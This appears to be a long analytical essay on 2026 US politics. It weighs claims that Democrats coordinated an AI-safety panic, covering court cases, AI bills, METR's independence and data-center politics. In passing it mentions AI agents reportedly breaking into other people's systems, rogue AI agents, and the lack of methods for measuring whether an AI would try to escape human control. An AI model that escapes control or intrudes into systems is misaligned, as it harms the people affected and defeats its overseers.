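Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users sued over these contacts in 2022. They argued that federal officials had pushed the platforms so hard that the platforms' decisions to remove posts became the government's own, in violation of the First Amendment. A federal judge in Louisiana agreed and barred much of the contact in July 2023. An appeals court narrowed his order.

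In June 2024, the Supreme Court threw out the order 6–3 in *Murthy v. Missouri*. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that none of the plaintiffs had standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue). To get an order against future conduct, a plaintiff had to show that a particular official had probably caused a particular platform to restrict that plaintiff's posts, and would probably do so again. The plaintiffs could not show this because the platforms had begun moderating such posts before many of the officials' contacts with them, and had their own reasons for doing so.

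The Court therefore never decided whether the Biden administration had broken the law. It is a mistake to cite the case as proof of censorship, as some conservatives do, or as proof that nothing improper happened. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, thought that at least one plaintiff had standing and that the officials had probably violated her rights.

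A month earlier the justices had ruled unanimously in *National Rifle Association (NRA) v. Vullo*. Maria Vullo, New York's top financial regulator under a Democratic governor, had allegedly offered to be lenient about an insurer's violations if it stopped doing business with the NRA. The Court held that an official may criticize a speaker but may not use regulatory threats to make others punish the speaker. People whose speech suffers from such coercion may still find it very hard to prove.

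### How the "censorship-industrial complex" spread

The "censorship-industrial complex" is the theory that government agencies, academics, nonprofits and technology companies work together to suppress conservative speech while claiming to fight disinformation. Type Investigations traces the phrase's first wide circulation to a February 2023 article by Margot Cleveland in The Federalist. The theory reached a far larger audience that March, when the journalists Michael Shellenberger and Matt Taibbi testified to Congress about internal Twitter documents that Elon Musk had given them.

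The reporters found nearly 30,000 posts on the subject between 2011 and March 2026. They came from 13,475 accounts, 71 percent of which had posted about it only once. Mike Benz, who worked briefly at the State Department at the end of Trump's first term and started the Foundation for Freedom Online in April 2022, posted most often. Shellenberger has credited Benz with showing him the extent of government involvement.

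Type Investigations calls the idea a conspiracy theory with "a grain of truth." The article discloses that two of its reporters had worked with Bellingcat, an investigative group that Benz's foundation has criticized. Its figures show that a few people did most of the promotion, but that does not make the idea false. Similarly, some people call the AI alarm an operation because it began with a few posts, but that does not prove it was one.

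The theory had practical effects. In April 2025 the State Department closed its office for tracking foreign disinformation, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Benz in an interview that he was ending "government-sponsored censorship" at the department. *How the 'Censorship-Industrial Complex' Narrative Went From Fringe to Trump Policy* (Hendrix, 2026) describes lawsuits, investigations, visa restrictions and harassment aimed at disinformation researchers.

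### "The Emerging AI Safety Blob"

Benz's organization, the Foundation for Freedom Online, applied the theory to AI on September 21, 2026, eight days after Hemingway's appearance. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) describes a self-reinforcing system in which AI companies commission safety evaluations, safety groups publicize alarming incidents, and donors subsidize journalists who cover them. It says the resulting fear leads to demands to give the evaluators more power. The Foundation argues that people who once policed social media are moving into AI safety, where they could influence what AI models say and who may use them.

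Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who founded the AI & Democracy Foundation. In 2021, when the Oversight Board that reviews Facebook's decisions was considering Trump's ban, Ovadya sent it a submission outlining measures such as a seven-day delay on posts, expert review, and switching off comments and sharing. Another measure, which he called "literacy friction", would have required people to watch instructional material and answer questions before they could see posts that broke the rules. In May 2023 OpenAI named him to a committee advising on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in letting the public help set rules for AI. The suggested topics included how an AI assistant should treat public figures and disputed views.

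The Foundation also points to organizations around Ovadya:

- He was a fellow of the German Marshall Fund, which had created Hamilton 68, a dashboard of accounts said to follow Russian influence campaigns.
- He wrote on AI for the *Journal of Democracy*, which belongs to the National Endowment for Democracy, a group that Congress funds to support democracy abroad. The Endowment published a report on AI rules in 2023 and a collection of essays on AI in 2024.
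- METR, the evaluator that Amodei named, has a chief executive who the Foundation says has advocated open borders. It also works with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government.

OpenAI's announcement of the grants confirms Ovadya's role, and RAND has always been funded mainly by government contracts. The Foundation is also right that Hamilton 68 was unreliable, since internal Twitter emails show that staff thought many of the listed accounts belonged to ordinary Americans. But the emails weaken its claim that the dashboard led to mass censorship, because they show that Twitter's staff distrusted the list. The article connects Ovadya to the dashboard only through the organization that made it.

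The Foundation says Ovadya lobbied for censorship of Trump, but Facebook had already suspended Trump when Ovadya wrote. The Foundation itself describes his proposals as alternatives to simply restoring or banning the account. Most of them would have restricted Trump less than the suspension did, but more than an ordinary user. A conservative can reasonably dislike them all, especially a comprehension test for readers. But the OpenAI program asked the public for ideas three years before anyone proposed putting evaluators inside AI companies, and its committee had no power over what ChatGPT said.

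The article shows that some people who worked on social media rules now work on AI. To show a common purpose, it would need evidence about their new work, such as a test that marks a model down for its political views. The career move alone is weak evidence, because people who have spent years studying how to govern one technology often turn to the next. But they also bring their old assumptions with them, which is a reason to examine the new work.

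METR's best-known work has little to do with speech. *The most important graph in AI right now*, an interview with its chief executive, Beth Barnes, explains how METR measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The figure was then about an hour, up from roughly 30 minutes seven months before. A regulator could use this number to decide that a model is too capable, but not to find out whether it favors Democrats. Barnes's opinion about borders has no bearing on the measurement. RAND's federal money is also poor evidence of Democratic purpose while Trump runs the government that pays it.

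Conservatives had firmer grounds for complaining about METR's independence. Eagleman (2026), in *The New York Post just named the group Silicon Valley wants*, relayed the *Post*'s report that METR's people included a former housemate of Amodei's and the housemate's wife, and called this "the same circle grading its own homework". METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. The AI newsletter writer SE Gyges (2026) quoted this disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and reached a similar conclusion to Eagleman's without making a censorship argument.

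But Gyges mainly complains that METR is too weak, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any access it grants. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) also asks whether Anthropic's arrangement will create meaningful oversight, and *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the evaluators' independence and their science. If these criticisms are right, METR could not impose political views on Anthropic. It might still fail to notice if Anthropic's models reflected the company's own views, because nobody has asked it to check.

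### Whom the executives support

Hemingway's first premise was that the top executives all side with the Democrats. Federal Election Commission filings, company announcements and the executives' public statements show more mixed allegiances.

| Company and leader | Support for Trump or Republicans | Ties to Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Altman gave $1 million to Trump's 2025 inauguration; OpenAI's president and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump super PAC | Altman's earlier gifts went mostly to Democrats |
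| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | A former Trump White House official sits on the board | Amodei backed Kamala Harris in 2024; the company hired several Biden officials |
| Google, Sundar Pichai | Company gift to the inauguration | Employees give mostly to Democrats |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | Company gift to the inauguration | Zuckerberg and his wife funded election offices in 2020, which many Republicans saw as help for Biden |
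| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | Company gift to the inauguration | Employees give mostly to Democrats |
| xAI, Elon Musk | More than $250 million for Trump and other Republicans in 2024 | Musk says he voted for Biden in 2020 |
| Nvidia, Jensen Huang | Company gift to the inauguration | None prominent |

Musk is enough to disprove the claim about "all" the executives. Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. in 2025, which made them some of its largest donors. The companies' gifts to Trump's inauguration, of up to $1 million each, are weaker evidence because large companies often donate to the inaugurations of presidents from both parties to gain access. These gifts show that the executives wanted good relations with Trump, not that they agree with him.

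Hemingway's description fits Anthropic best. Its early investors included Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, both major Democratic donors. In a staff memo that leaked in March 2026, Amodei wrote that the administration disliked the company partly because it had not donated to Trump. He later apologized for the memo's tone. But Public First Action, which Anthropic helped fund, supports candidates of both parties.

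The day after Hemingway spoke, news broke that Jay Carney, Obama's former press secretary, was joining SV Angel, the venture capital firm of the Democratic donor Ron Conway, to run Project Blueprint. The New York Times journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin wrote in a post that the project aimed to rebuild bonds between AI leaders and Democrats who were demanding new rules. Strom embedded the post in his September 15 article.

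A conservative could fairly take this as a sign that the industry was preparing for a change of power. But the need to rebuild bonds suggests that they were weak. According to Sorkin's post, the Democrats whom Carney hoped to win over were the ones asking for regulation, so the project looks more like an attempt by the industry to improve relations with its likely regulators. That could lead to a bargain in which officials give the companies mild rules in exchange for favors, possibly including some related to speech. The public announcement of the project is not evidence of such a bargain.

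### What the three federal proposals would let officials do

When Hemingway spoke, senators were negotiating their own bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the bill would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. Such a duty can apply to speech if the law doesn't define the harms it covers. Senators Rand Paul, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had voted against the Kids Online Safety Act in 2024 partly because they feared its duty of care would lead platforms to remove lawful material.

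*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the main powers in the three proposals before Congress in December. None of those powers concerns a model's opinions or the lawful speech of its users.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with cosponsors from both parties. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's original requirements as risk-management plans, outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk.

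The MONITOR Act, like the FRONTIER Act, would have independent organizations check the models. Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does.

Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and the Commerce Department's AI testing center could require a set level of human oversight. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process and would limit the emergency power to stop a model to cases of "serious and immediate danger".

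These powers could still affect speech indirectly. Blocking a model stops all its answers, including harmless ones, and courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects what a model writes. Under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, if a court counted a false statement about a politician as an unintended action against a third party, a cautious company might stop its model from discussing politicians. For a conservative worried about speech, the final definitions of "dangerous" and "action" will therefore matter more than the sponsors' party.

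Many conservatives distrust the MONITOR Act's sponsor, Senator Adam Schiff, who led the first impeachment of Trump. On the day of Hemingway's appearance, he called for monitors inside AI companies. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) complained that technology companies had been left to regulate themselves, and the risks he named were rogue AI agents and threats to national security and the economy. But he also gave social media and "foreign interference online" as earlier cases in which Congress had failed to act. To someone who thinks the fight against foreign interference was censorship, this sounds like a plan for more censorship.

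Better evidence for the fear comes from California, where Democrats were willing to regulate AI-made political speech. Their 2024 law restricted deceptive AI-made images, audio and video of candidates around elections. The creator of a parody video of Kamala Harris sued, and in August 2025 a federal judge struck the law down as a violation of the First Amendment.

Hemingway's point about timing is also sound. Hashim and colleagues note that most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would start in July 2028, about six months before the next president takes office. Trump's successor, of either party, would therefore do most of the regulating. But the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost at once, and Trump's Commerce Secretary would hold it first.

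### How the Trump administration has used its power

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that must not distort a model's answers. A company that breaks these terms can lose its contract and have to pay for shutting the system down.

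The order covers only what the government buys, and a buyer may choose its product. It also directs agencies to be hesitant about regulating models in the private market. Still, a company that does not want to maintain two versions of a model may change the one it sells to everyone. To enforce the rule, an official must also judge whether an answer is partisan, and none of the powers that Hashim and colleagues describe in the three proposals requires such a judgment.

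Trump's government has treated Anthropic more harshly. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The department answered that a supplier should not decide how the military uses lawful tools, which is a reasonable position in a contract dispute.

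In late February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked both measures, finding that the government was probably punishing the company for publicly criticizing it. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under another law while that case continued.

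The export controls on Fable 5 followed later in the year. The White House's AI task force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. So the executive branch can already delay a model or punish its maker without any of the three bills.

Some of Trump's supporters wanted him to go further. Strom's September 15 article also embedded a post by the conservative lawyer Will Chamberlain, who called the alarm another reason to "vaporize Anthropic" because "left-wing morons" ran it. That would punish a company for its leaders' politics, which is what Hemingway feared from the left.

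### An approval power in either party's hands

Hemingway's worry is most convincing without the claim of a Democratic plot. Suppose a company must get approval before releasing a model, and each month of delay costs it a billion dollars. While the application is pending, an official complains to the company about the model's answers on immigration. Nobody orders a change or links the complaint to the application, but the company changes the answers and gets its approval.

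The law behind the approval doesn't have to mention speech for officials to use it against speech. *Vullo* concerned insurance rules. In September 2025 Brendan Carr, the Republican chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses broadcasters, publicly threatened action over a monologue by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC took Kimmel off the air for several days. The New York regulator in *Vullo* served under a Democratic governor and Trump made Carr chairman, so neither party can count on its own officials not to use such a power.

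Under *Murthy*, a court might not help users who found that a model no longer discussed certain subjects, because they would have to trace the change to a particular official, and the company could say it had its own reasons. The company would have a much better claim, as Anthropic's lawsuit shows, but it would be suing the agency whose approval it needs for its next model.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. This makes the problem worse, because an official has more room to refuse a model for a hidden reason when nobody can say exactly what a safe model is. Cotra wants companies and evaluators to publish their evidence so that a science of AI safety can develop. Publication would also make political refusals easier to detect, particularly if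 the law listed the dangers that could justify a refusal and gave the regulator a deadline. Curi describes the White House's own framework as voluntary and the wider regulatory apparatus as ad hoc, so the present system has fewer of these protections than a well-written statute would.

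## The claim that Democrats coordinated the alarm for the midterms

Three days after Hemingway spoke of a "massive op" on television, her magazine published *You Know The AI Panic Is An Op* (Lyman, 2026). Lyman pointed out that Barack Obama, Kamala Harris, Pete Buttigieg, Hakeem Jeffries and Representative Ro Khanna of California had all begun warning about AI within a few days. She argued that politicians rarely agree so quickly, even within one party. The five might each have reached the same conclusion alone, she wrote, "or maybe the talking points went out."

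Lyman also quoted Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, who had warned that Democrats could seize the issue if Republicans gave it up. She then quoted the Democratic strategist Morris Katz, who had predicted that his party would gain seats if Jeffries and Schumer jointly pushed for a moratorium on data centers. Lyman wrote that Katz had "let the cat out of the bag". Like Hemingway, she acknowledged that there were good reasons to worry about AI.

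The next day Douglas Andrews alleged "coordination of their talking points" in The Patriot Post's *What's Behind the Sudden AI Shriek-Fest?* (2026). He added that Harris had earlier called it "imperative" for the United States to remain the global leader on AI but now wanted to slow down.

Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, went further than either of them. He saw circumstantial evidence that someone had planned the panic and staged the incidents that set it off. He cited the Wall Street Journal's early story on Coxon and pointed out that Democrats in Congress had bills ready and that Obama had been consulting with Anthropic for some time. But he conceded that "there is no direct proof."

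### The comparison with earlier panics

Several writers argued from history. Miranda Devine, a New York Post columnist, pointed on September 13 to the approaching midterms and to the politics of climate change. Strom added COVID-19 and Y2K, the fear that computers would fail on January 1, 2000. He thought elites had used each of these scares to gain control.

The historian Victor Davis Hanson gives the longest list in *AI and the Same Old Politicized Hysteria* (2026). It starts with Paul Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller about overpopulation and continues through nuclear winter, global warming and #MeToo. Hanson writes that Democrats seized on Coxon's warning "almost on cue", six weeks before an election, because they needed a new existential crisis to blame on Trump.

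These precedents are a reason to doubt a frightening forecast, but they are weak evidence about who started the alarm. Y2K is a particularly poor example of a Democratic scheme, since a Republican Congress passed a law in 1998 to help companies share information about the problem. In most of Hanson's cases, someone outside politics raised the fear first, such as a biologist, an astronomer, or the makers of a television film. He grants that the worries about pollution and sexual harassment began with real wrongs. He describes what the politicians did next as "never letting a crisis go to waste", which means exploiting a crisis that already exists.

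Hanson thought the reaction to a June decision was better evidence of bad faith. The administration had barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models, and people who campaign about AI risk objected, even though Anthropic itself had publicized the models' cybersecurity risks. But these campaigners fear that a model will act against its makers' wishes, and restricting access by nationality does little to prevent that, so they could consistently oppose the order.

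He also mentioned that two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Josh Hawley, had been proposing AI regulation for years, which counts against the idea that Democrats invented the issue in September.

### A campaign theme or a concealed operation

Political parties routinely coordinate their messages by commissioning polls and sending candidates suggested lines. An information operation involves coordination too, but it also hides who is behind it. To show that Democrats ran one, a critic would need evidence of something like a payment to Coxon through a third party, or a plan from before September 8 to start a panic and disguise its origin.

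Katz's forecast is strong evidence of electoral motive, but he made it openly. DeSantis assumed the issue already existed and that either party could claim it. Harris's change of tone may well be opportunism, though it's less of a reversal than Andrews suggests. She had already warned about AI-assisted cyberattacks and bioweapons in a London speech in November 2023, and the treaty she proposed in September 2026 would have slowed China too.

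Obama's conversation with Jeffries comes closest to private planning. In *Barack Obama Tells Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries to Organize the AI Control*, Sundance (2026) treated it as an instruction to prepare an "AI Control Bill" as the party's first priority for 2027. Sundance is the pen name of the main writer at The Conservative Treehouse, a pro-Trump blog. He quoted the New York Times at length, but the quotations support a milder reading, in which Obama was answering a question from Jeffries and recommended "a very public conversation". Obama also said that AI could help to cure diseases.

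Obama did privately advise Jeffries, his party's House leader, to make AI a priority. This is good evidence of a party strategy but weak evidence of a coordinated operation, because the conversation took place two days after Coxon's posts and Obama's office then gave the Times a partial transcript. In his article, Strom embedded a social media post whose writer pointed out that, according to the Times, Jeffries's question "explicitly mentioned" the Anthropic whistleblower's resignation. The writer evidently found this suspicious, but Jeffries would also have mentioned the resignation if he had simply been following the news.

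Strom's other evidence has similar problems:

- Sources often give one newspaper a story early on condition that it waits to publish. The Journal's head start suggests that Coxon, or someone helping him, planned the publicity. It doesn't connect him to the Democratic Party.
- Bills take months to write, so finished bills show that some lawmakers had been working on AI before Coxon resigned. This contradicts Lyman's complaint that Democrats had only just discovered the subject. A Republican, Jay Obernolte, had introduced one of the main AI bills in July.
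- Obama's contact with Anthropic is a better lead. If he and the company had discussed the timing of the alarm beforehand, that would be coordination. But the contact alone doesn't show it, and the alarm began with an attack on Anthropic by a man who had just left it.
- Strom labels as speculation the idea that OpenAI knew its test environment was defective before the Hugging Face intrusion. A staged intrusion would also have required OpenAI, whose president had given millions to a pro-Trump super PAC, to embarrass itself for the Democrats' benefit.

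### What the five Democrats asked for

If party officials had distributed talking points, the five would probably have asked for much the same thing. The table lists their requests as Lyman quotes them, except Jeffries's, which comes from ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026).

| Democrat | Pace of development | Rules at home | Agreement abroad |
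|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | None quoted | Laws on safety, and plans for jobs and children | None quoted |
| Harris | Slow the frontier | "Common-sense safety standards" | Treaty with countries like China |
| Buttigieg | Unspecified "limits" | A "kill switch" for rogue AI, and rules that could change every 30 days | None quoted |
| Jeffries | Slow down | "Decisive action", without details | None quoted |
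| Khanna | Ban self-improving AI | A federal AI agency | None quoted |

Khanna's ban would be by far the most drastic of these policies, because frontier companies now rely on AI to help build the next AI systems. Under Buttigieg's kill switch proposal, they could continue as long as they could shut a system down. Obama said "we can't stuff AI back in a box" and spent much of his answer on jobs and the technology's benefits. Only Harris is quoted asking for a treaty. None of the five quotations mentions the data center moratorium that Katz thought would win seats.

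Lyman herself wrote that the five wanted treaties, oversight, a moratorium or a shutdown, and that "the wording may vary". They share the view that AI is moving fast and the government should act. Amodei, Altman and Musk had expressed the same view by September 13.

Harris and Jeffries both spoke of slowing the "pace" of development, openly borrowing from Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Jeffries added "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged", and Harris cited what industry leaders had said "over the weekend". The essay had come out that Saturday.

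Other Democrats chose different policies. *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals* (Colvin, 2026) reported that Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia wanted inspectors in the frontier companies, stronger defenses against bioterrorism and an AI treaty. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California to speed up a law on independent oversight and kill switches. Colvin wrote that Democrats "sense a political opening". Several of the people in her story were likely candidates for president, so each had reason to speak quickly and to offer something the others hadn't.

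The left wasn't united either. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the progressive magazine The American Prospect, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Democrats were panicking when they could use existing laws. They suspected that AI companies wanted to slow down because the companies were burning through money.

### How much the timing proves

Lyman's main evidence is that similar statements were made within a short time. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely those statements were without talking points, as a small calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

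Suppose a reader initially puts the chance that party officials sent out talking points at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. If officials did send them, the chance that five leading Democrats would give similar warnings within a week is perhaps 90 percent. Otherwise, the chance depends on what else happened that week.

| Invented case | Chance of the five warnings with talking points | Chance without talking points | Ratio | Reader's belief afterwards |
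|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet week | 90% | 1% | 90 | 96% |
| AI leads the news | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |

The last column comes from multiplying the starting odds by the ratio. In the second row, 1/4 times 1.5 gives odds of 3/8, which is a probability of 3/11, or about 27 percent. The same five statements would be nearly conclusive in a quiet week, but here they raise the probability only slightly.

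The differences between the five are evidence against coordination. Suppose demands as varied as theirs had a 30 percent chance if talking points went out and a 70 percent chance if they didn't. The odds of 3/8 are then multiplied by 3/7, and the probability of coordination falls to about 14 percent, below the reader's starting estimate.

If 60 percent seems too generous, using 30 percent instead makes the second row end at 43 percent. That would justify looking for a memo, but it is still less than an even chance. The 60 percent could also be too low, because Lyman chose her five after they had spoken. If 50 prominent Democrats each had a one in five chance of commenting on the biggest story of the week, about ten would do so without prompting.

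Coxon's resignation, Anthropic's misuse report and Amodei's essay all came within five days in the week of September 8. Any politician who went on a Sunday program that weekend could expect a question about AI.

### The same test for the conservative articles

The articles alleging coordination also appeared within days of one another, and their writers used many of the same words and comparisons.

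| Shared element | Where it appeared in September |
|---|---|
| "Op" or "psyop" | Hemingway, 13th; web address of an article by Strom, 14th; Lyman, 16th |
| "Sudden" or "all of a sudden" | Stone, 15th; Lyman, 16th; The Patriot Post, 17th; Hanson, 22nd |
| Comparison with COVID | Stone, 15th; Strom, 16th |
| Comparison with climate change | Devine, 13th; Strom, 16th; Trump, as quoted in The Patriot Post, 17th; Hanson, 22nd |
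| The same five Democrats | Lyman, 16th; The Patriot Post, 17th |

Some matches are even closer. Strom's first article and Thorne's *The Birth of a Panic* (2026) came out little more than an hour apart on September 11. Thorne's piece ran on PJ Media with a summary promising to reveal the "orchestrated launch" of a panic. Both articles used the same photograph, which also appeared on Strom's September 15 article and on Townhall's copy of Hanson's column. Townhall ran that column word for word two days after Hanson published it.

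The overlap among these articles has ordinary explanations, though by Lyman's standard it would count as an operation. HotAir, PJ Media and Townhall have the same owner and apparently draw on the same stock of pictures. Hanson's column is syndicated, so other sites reprint it under his name. Stone linked to the New York Post's column on the suspicious timing. Lyman works for Hemingway. All these writers were also responding to the same news and shared a distrust of the Democrats.

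Political opponents can also arrive at nearly the same word. LaChance's article on AI "hysteria" and Wimbish and Dayen's article on Democratic "hysterics" came out on the same day from opposite ends of American politics.

The known ties among the conservative outlets are closer than any Lyman showed among the five Democrats. But none of those ties is secret, and nobody needed to coordinate in private to produce these articles.

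### Memos, polls and private advice

Direct evidence of what Democrats planned is much stronger than similar wording, and there is a fair amount of it. On September 13, Jeffries said on television that his caucus would meet that Tuesday and give AI a high priority. Parties use caucus meetings to agree on a message, and he announced this one publicly beforehand.

Private advice that leaked that week told Democratic candidates to avoid the subject of AI regulation. *Consultants Urge Democrats to Dodge AI Debate* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a Politico report of September 17 that strategists in three top-tier House races were giving this advice because they feared technology groups would spend heavily against anyone who raised the issue. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the party created the panic to win those races. It doesn't rule out a plan by other Democrats, but it shows that the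 party had no single message nine days after Coxon's posts.

By the end of October, many campaigns had decided that talking about AI was worth the risk. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) reported that a Democratic group called Tomorrow Together was spending $4 million against Republican incumbents in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. The ads attacked the incumbents for voting in May 2025 for a budget bill that would have blocked state AI regulation for ten years. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

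Tomorrow Together had commissioned polls in the four districts. Voters there trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable, and they worried more about efforts to block state AI laws than about data center controversies. The group then gave the polls to Axios. This is coordinated, poll-tested messaging meant to win seats, and "op" would be an accurate word for it if the word meant only that.

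The wider campaign was similar. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for federal office or governor with ads about "tech accountability", and put the spending at about $60 million. It found only two ads that mentioned Big Tech from 2020 to 2024. The 2026 ads most often linked technology companies and data centers to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, though some candidates warned of AI's dangers. If Democrats had manufactured a fear of extinction, they would presumably have used it more in their ads.

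Tech Oversight, an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep running against the industry, argues that more than 130 campaigns reached this message through their own polling. Campaigns in the same party often share pollsters and consultants, so these may have been less independent than the group suggests, but parties normally spread messages this way.

The interest had also been growing before September. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) cites a count, supplied by the research firm Upswing, of nearly 30,000 posts on X and 3,868 press releases by 21 possible Democratic candidates for president. Between January 1 and October 15, their mentions of technology nearly quadrupled on X and nearly tripled in press releases. The totals don't show how much of the rise came after September 8. But the US director of Reset Tech, which commissioned the research,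 said AI regulation had become a top issue over six months, and much of the material in the press releases was about data centers and phone bans in schools.

Republicans were getting similar advice. In August, Isenstadt obtained a memo from the Senate Republicans' campaign committee that called data centers a "sleeper issue for the entire election cycle" (Isenstadt, 2026, *GOP warns AI companies that data centers are politically radioactive*). In September, Trump's pollster, Tony Fabrizio, told Republican candidates to stress the conditions they would put on construction (Isenstadt, 2026, *Trump pollster gives GOP a data center survival guide*). Nobody took either document as proof that Republicans had invented the complaints about data centers.

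### The predicted "October surprise"

Most claims about an operation are hard to check because they are vague, but The Conservative Treehouse published one that events could disprove. On September 14, Sundance (2026), in *President Trump Notes AI is Being Politicized*, predicted that somebody would stage an AI disaster before the election. He suggested that an "AI frontier virus" already existed and that its operators had broken into their target and were waiting for the right moment. The target might be the banks, the airlines, the power grid or military communications. After the attack, he wrote, Obama, Schumer, Musk and Amodei would say they had warned everyone and would blame Trump and Sacks.

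No such attack seems to have happened. On October 29, five days before the election, Curi described the Democrats' new AI ads, which were about a budget vote from the previous year. Democrats probably would not have chosen that theme if an AI had just brought down a bank or an airline. In an article the next day, Curi and Mills still wrote about AI in terms of anxiety, data centers and regulation.

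The failure is evidence against Sundance's theory of a joint plan by the companies and the Democrats, since he derived the prediction from it. It is much weaker evidence against Lyman, who never suggested that anyone would stage a disaster. The prediction was also flawed from the start. Companies had already reported AI agents breaking into other people's systems, so a real accident in October was quite possible, and Sundance's readers would have taken it as proof that he was right.

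### After November 3

Andrews thought Democrats feared failing to win back the House and did not fear AI at all. If so, their interest in AI should have faded after the midterms.

The alarm continued after the midterms. On November 24, *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) reported that possible presidential candidates were competing over AI and that a scandal about the chipmaker Nvidia and China had given them new material. A week later, *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that the front-runners for 2028 had already drawn "clear dividing lines".

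This refutes the idea that AI was only a midterm issue for Democrats, but they could easily still have an electoral motive after the midterms. People who hope to run for president in 2028 have as much reason to talk about AI in November as congressional candidates had in September. A month is also a short time to judge whether politicians mean what they say.

The bills are somewhat better evidence of real interest, because writing them takes work that few voters notice. In early December, all three major proposals in Congress to regulate frontier AI had Democratic sponsors. The SAFE AI Act also had a Republican backer, which makes it less useful for attacking Republicans.

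## The claim that Democrats manufactured the opposition to data centers

On September 16, the day Lyman's article appeared in The Federalist, PJ Media published *Here's the Big Reason Why Data Center Derangement Syndrome* (Taft, 2026). According to the rest of the headline, the syndrome had "just taken center stage" for Democrats. The phrase "Data Center Derangement Syndrome" adapts "Trump Derangement Syndrome", a conservative term for irrational hatred of the president. PJ Media's keywords for the article included Barack Obama, "government control" and "political strategy".

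The change came about a year earlier than the word "just" suggests. Fortune (2025) reported that Abigail Spanberger won the governorship of Virginia in November 2025 after calling on technology companies to pay their "fair share" for the grid. Mikie Sherrill made a similar demand and won in New Jersey. In Georgia, two Democrats unseated Republicans on the commission that sets electricity rates, after one of the Democrats complained that large technology companies were getting "sweetheart deals".

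Taft's headline also fits two different accusations. A party can promote an issue because voters already care about it, or it can persuade them to care, and only the second would be manufacturing opposition.

Other PJ Media writers blamed other people. On September 2, Moran (2026), in *The Backlash Against the Data Center Backlash Has Begun*, wrote that "Someone, somewhere, somehow" had started a disinformation campaign and that Beijing was feeding it. Two weeks earlier, Pinsker (2026), in *Republicans Are Pandering to Data Center Hysteria*, complained that Republicans had "stooped to pandering". He pointed out that Steve Bannon and Tucker Carlson were attacking data centers, and that conservatives had not decided whether to defend them as good business or oppose them as populists. In his September 23 article, *AI and Data Centers Are Politically Losers* (Pinsker, 2026), he urged Trump and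 his party to support them anyway. If Republicans were opposing data centers to win votes, many of their own voters must have objected already.

### The case against the left

Geraghty made the fullest version of the accusation before any of these articles appeared. In *How the Left Convinced Americans*, published in National Review in spring 2026, he argued that progressives had turned the public against data centers. He recalled that in 2024 Democratic governors such as Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania and Gretchen Whitmer of Michigan had welcomed plans to reopen nuclear plants to power data centers. The party's left wing then organized against the industry. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop new data center construction nationwide. Geraghty cited a Washington Post poll in which the share of Virginia voters who would be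 comfortable with a new data center in their community fell from 69 percent in 2023 to 35 percent.

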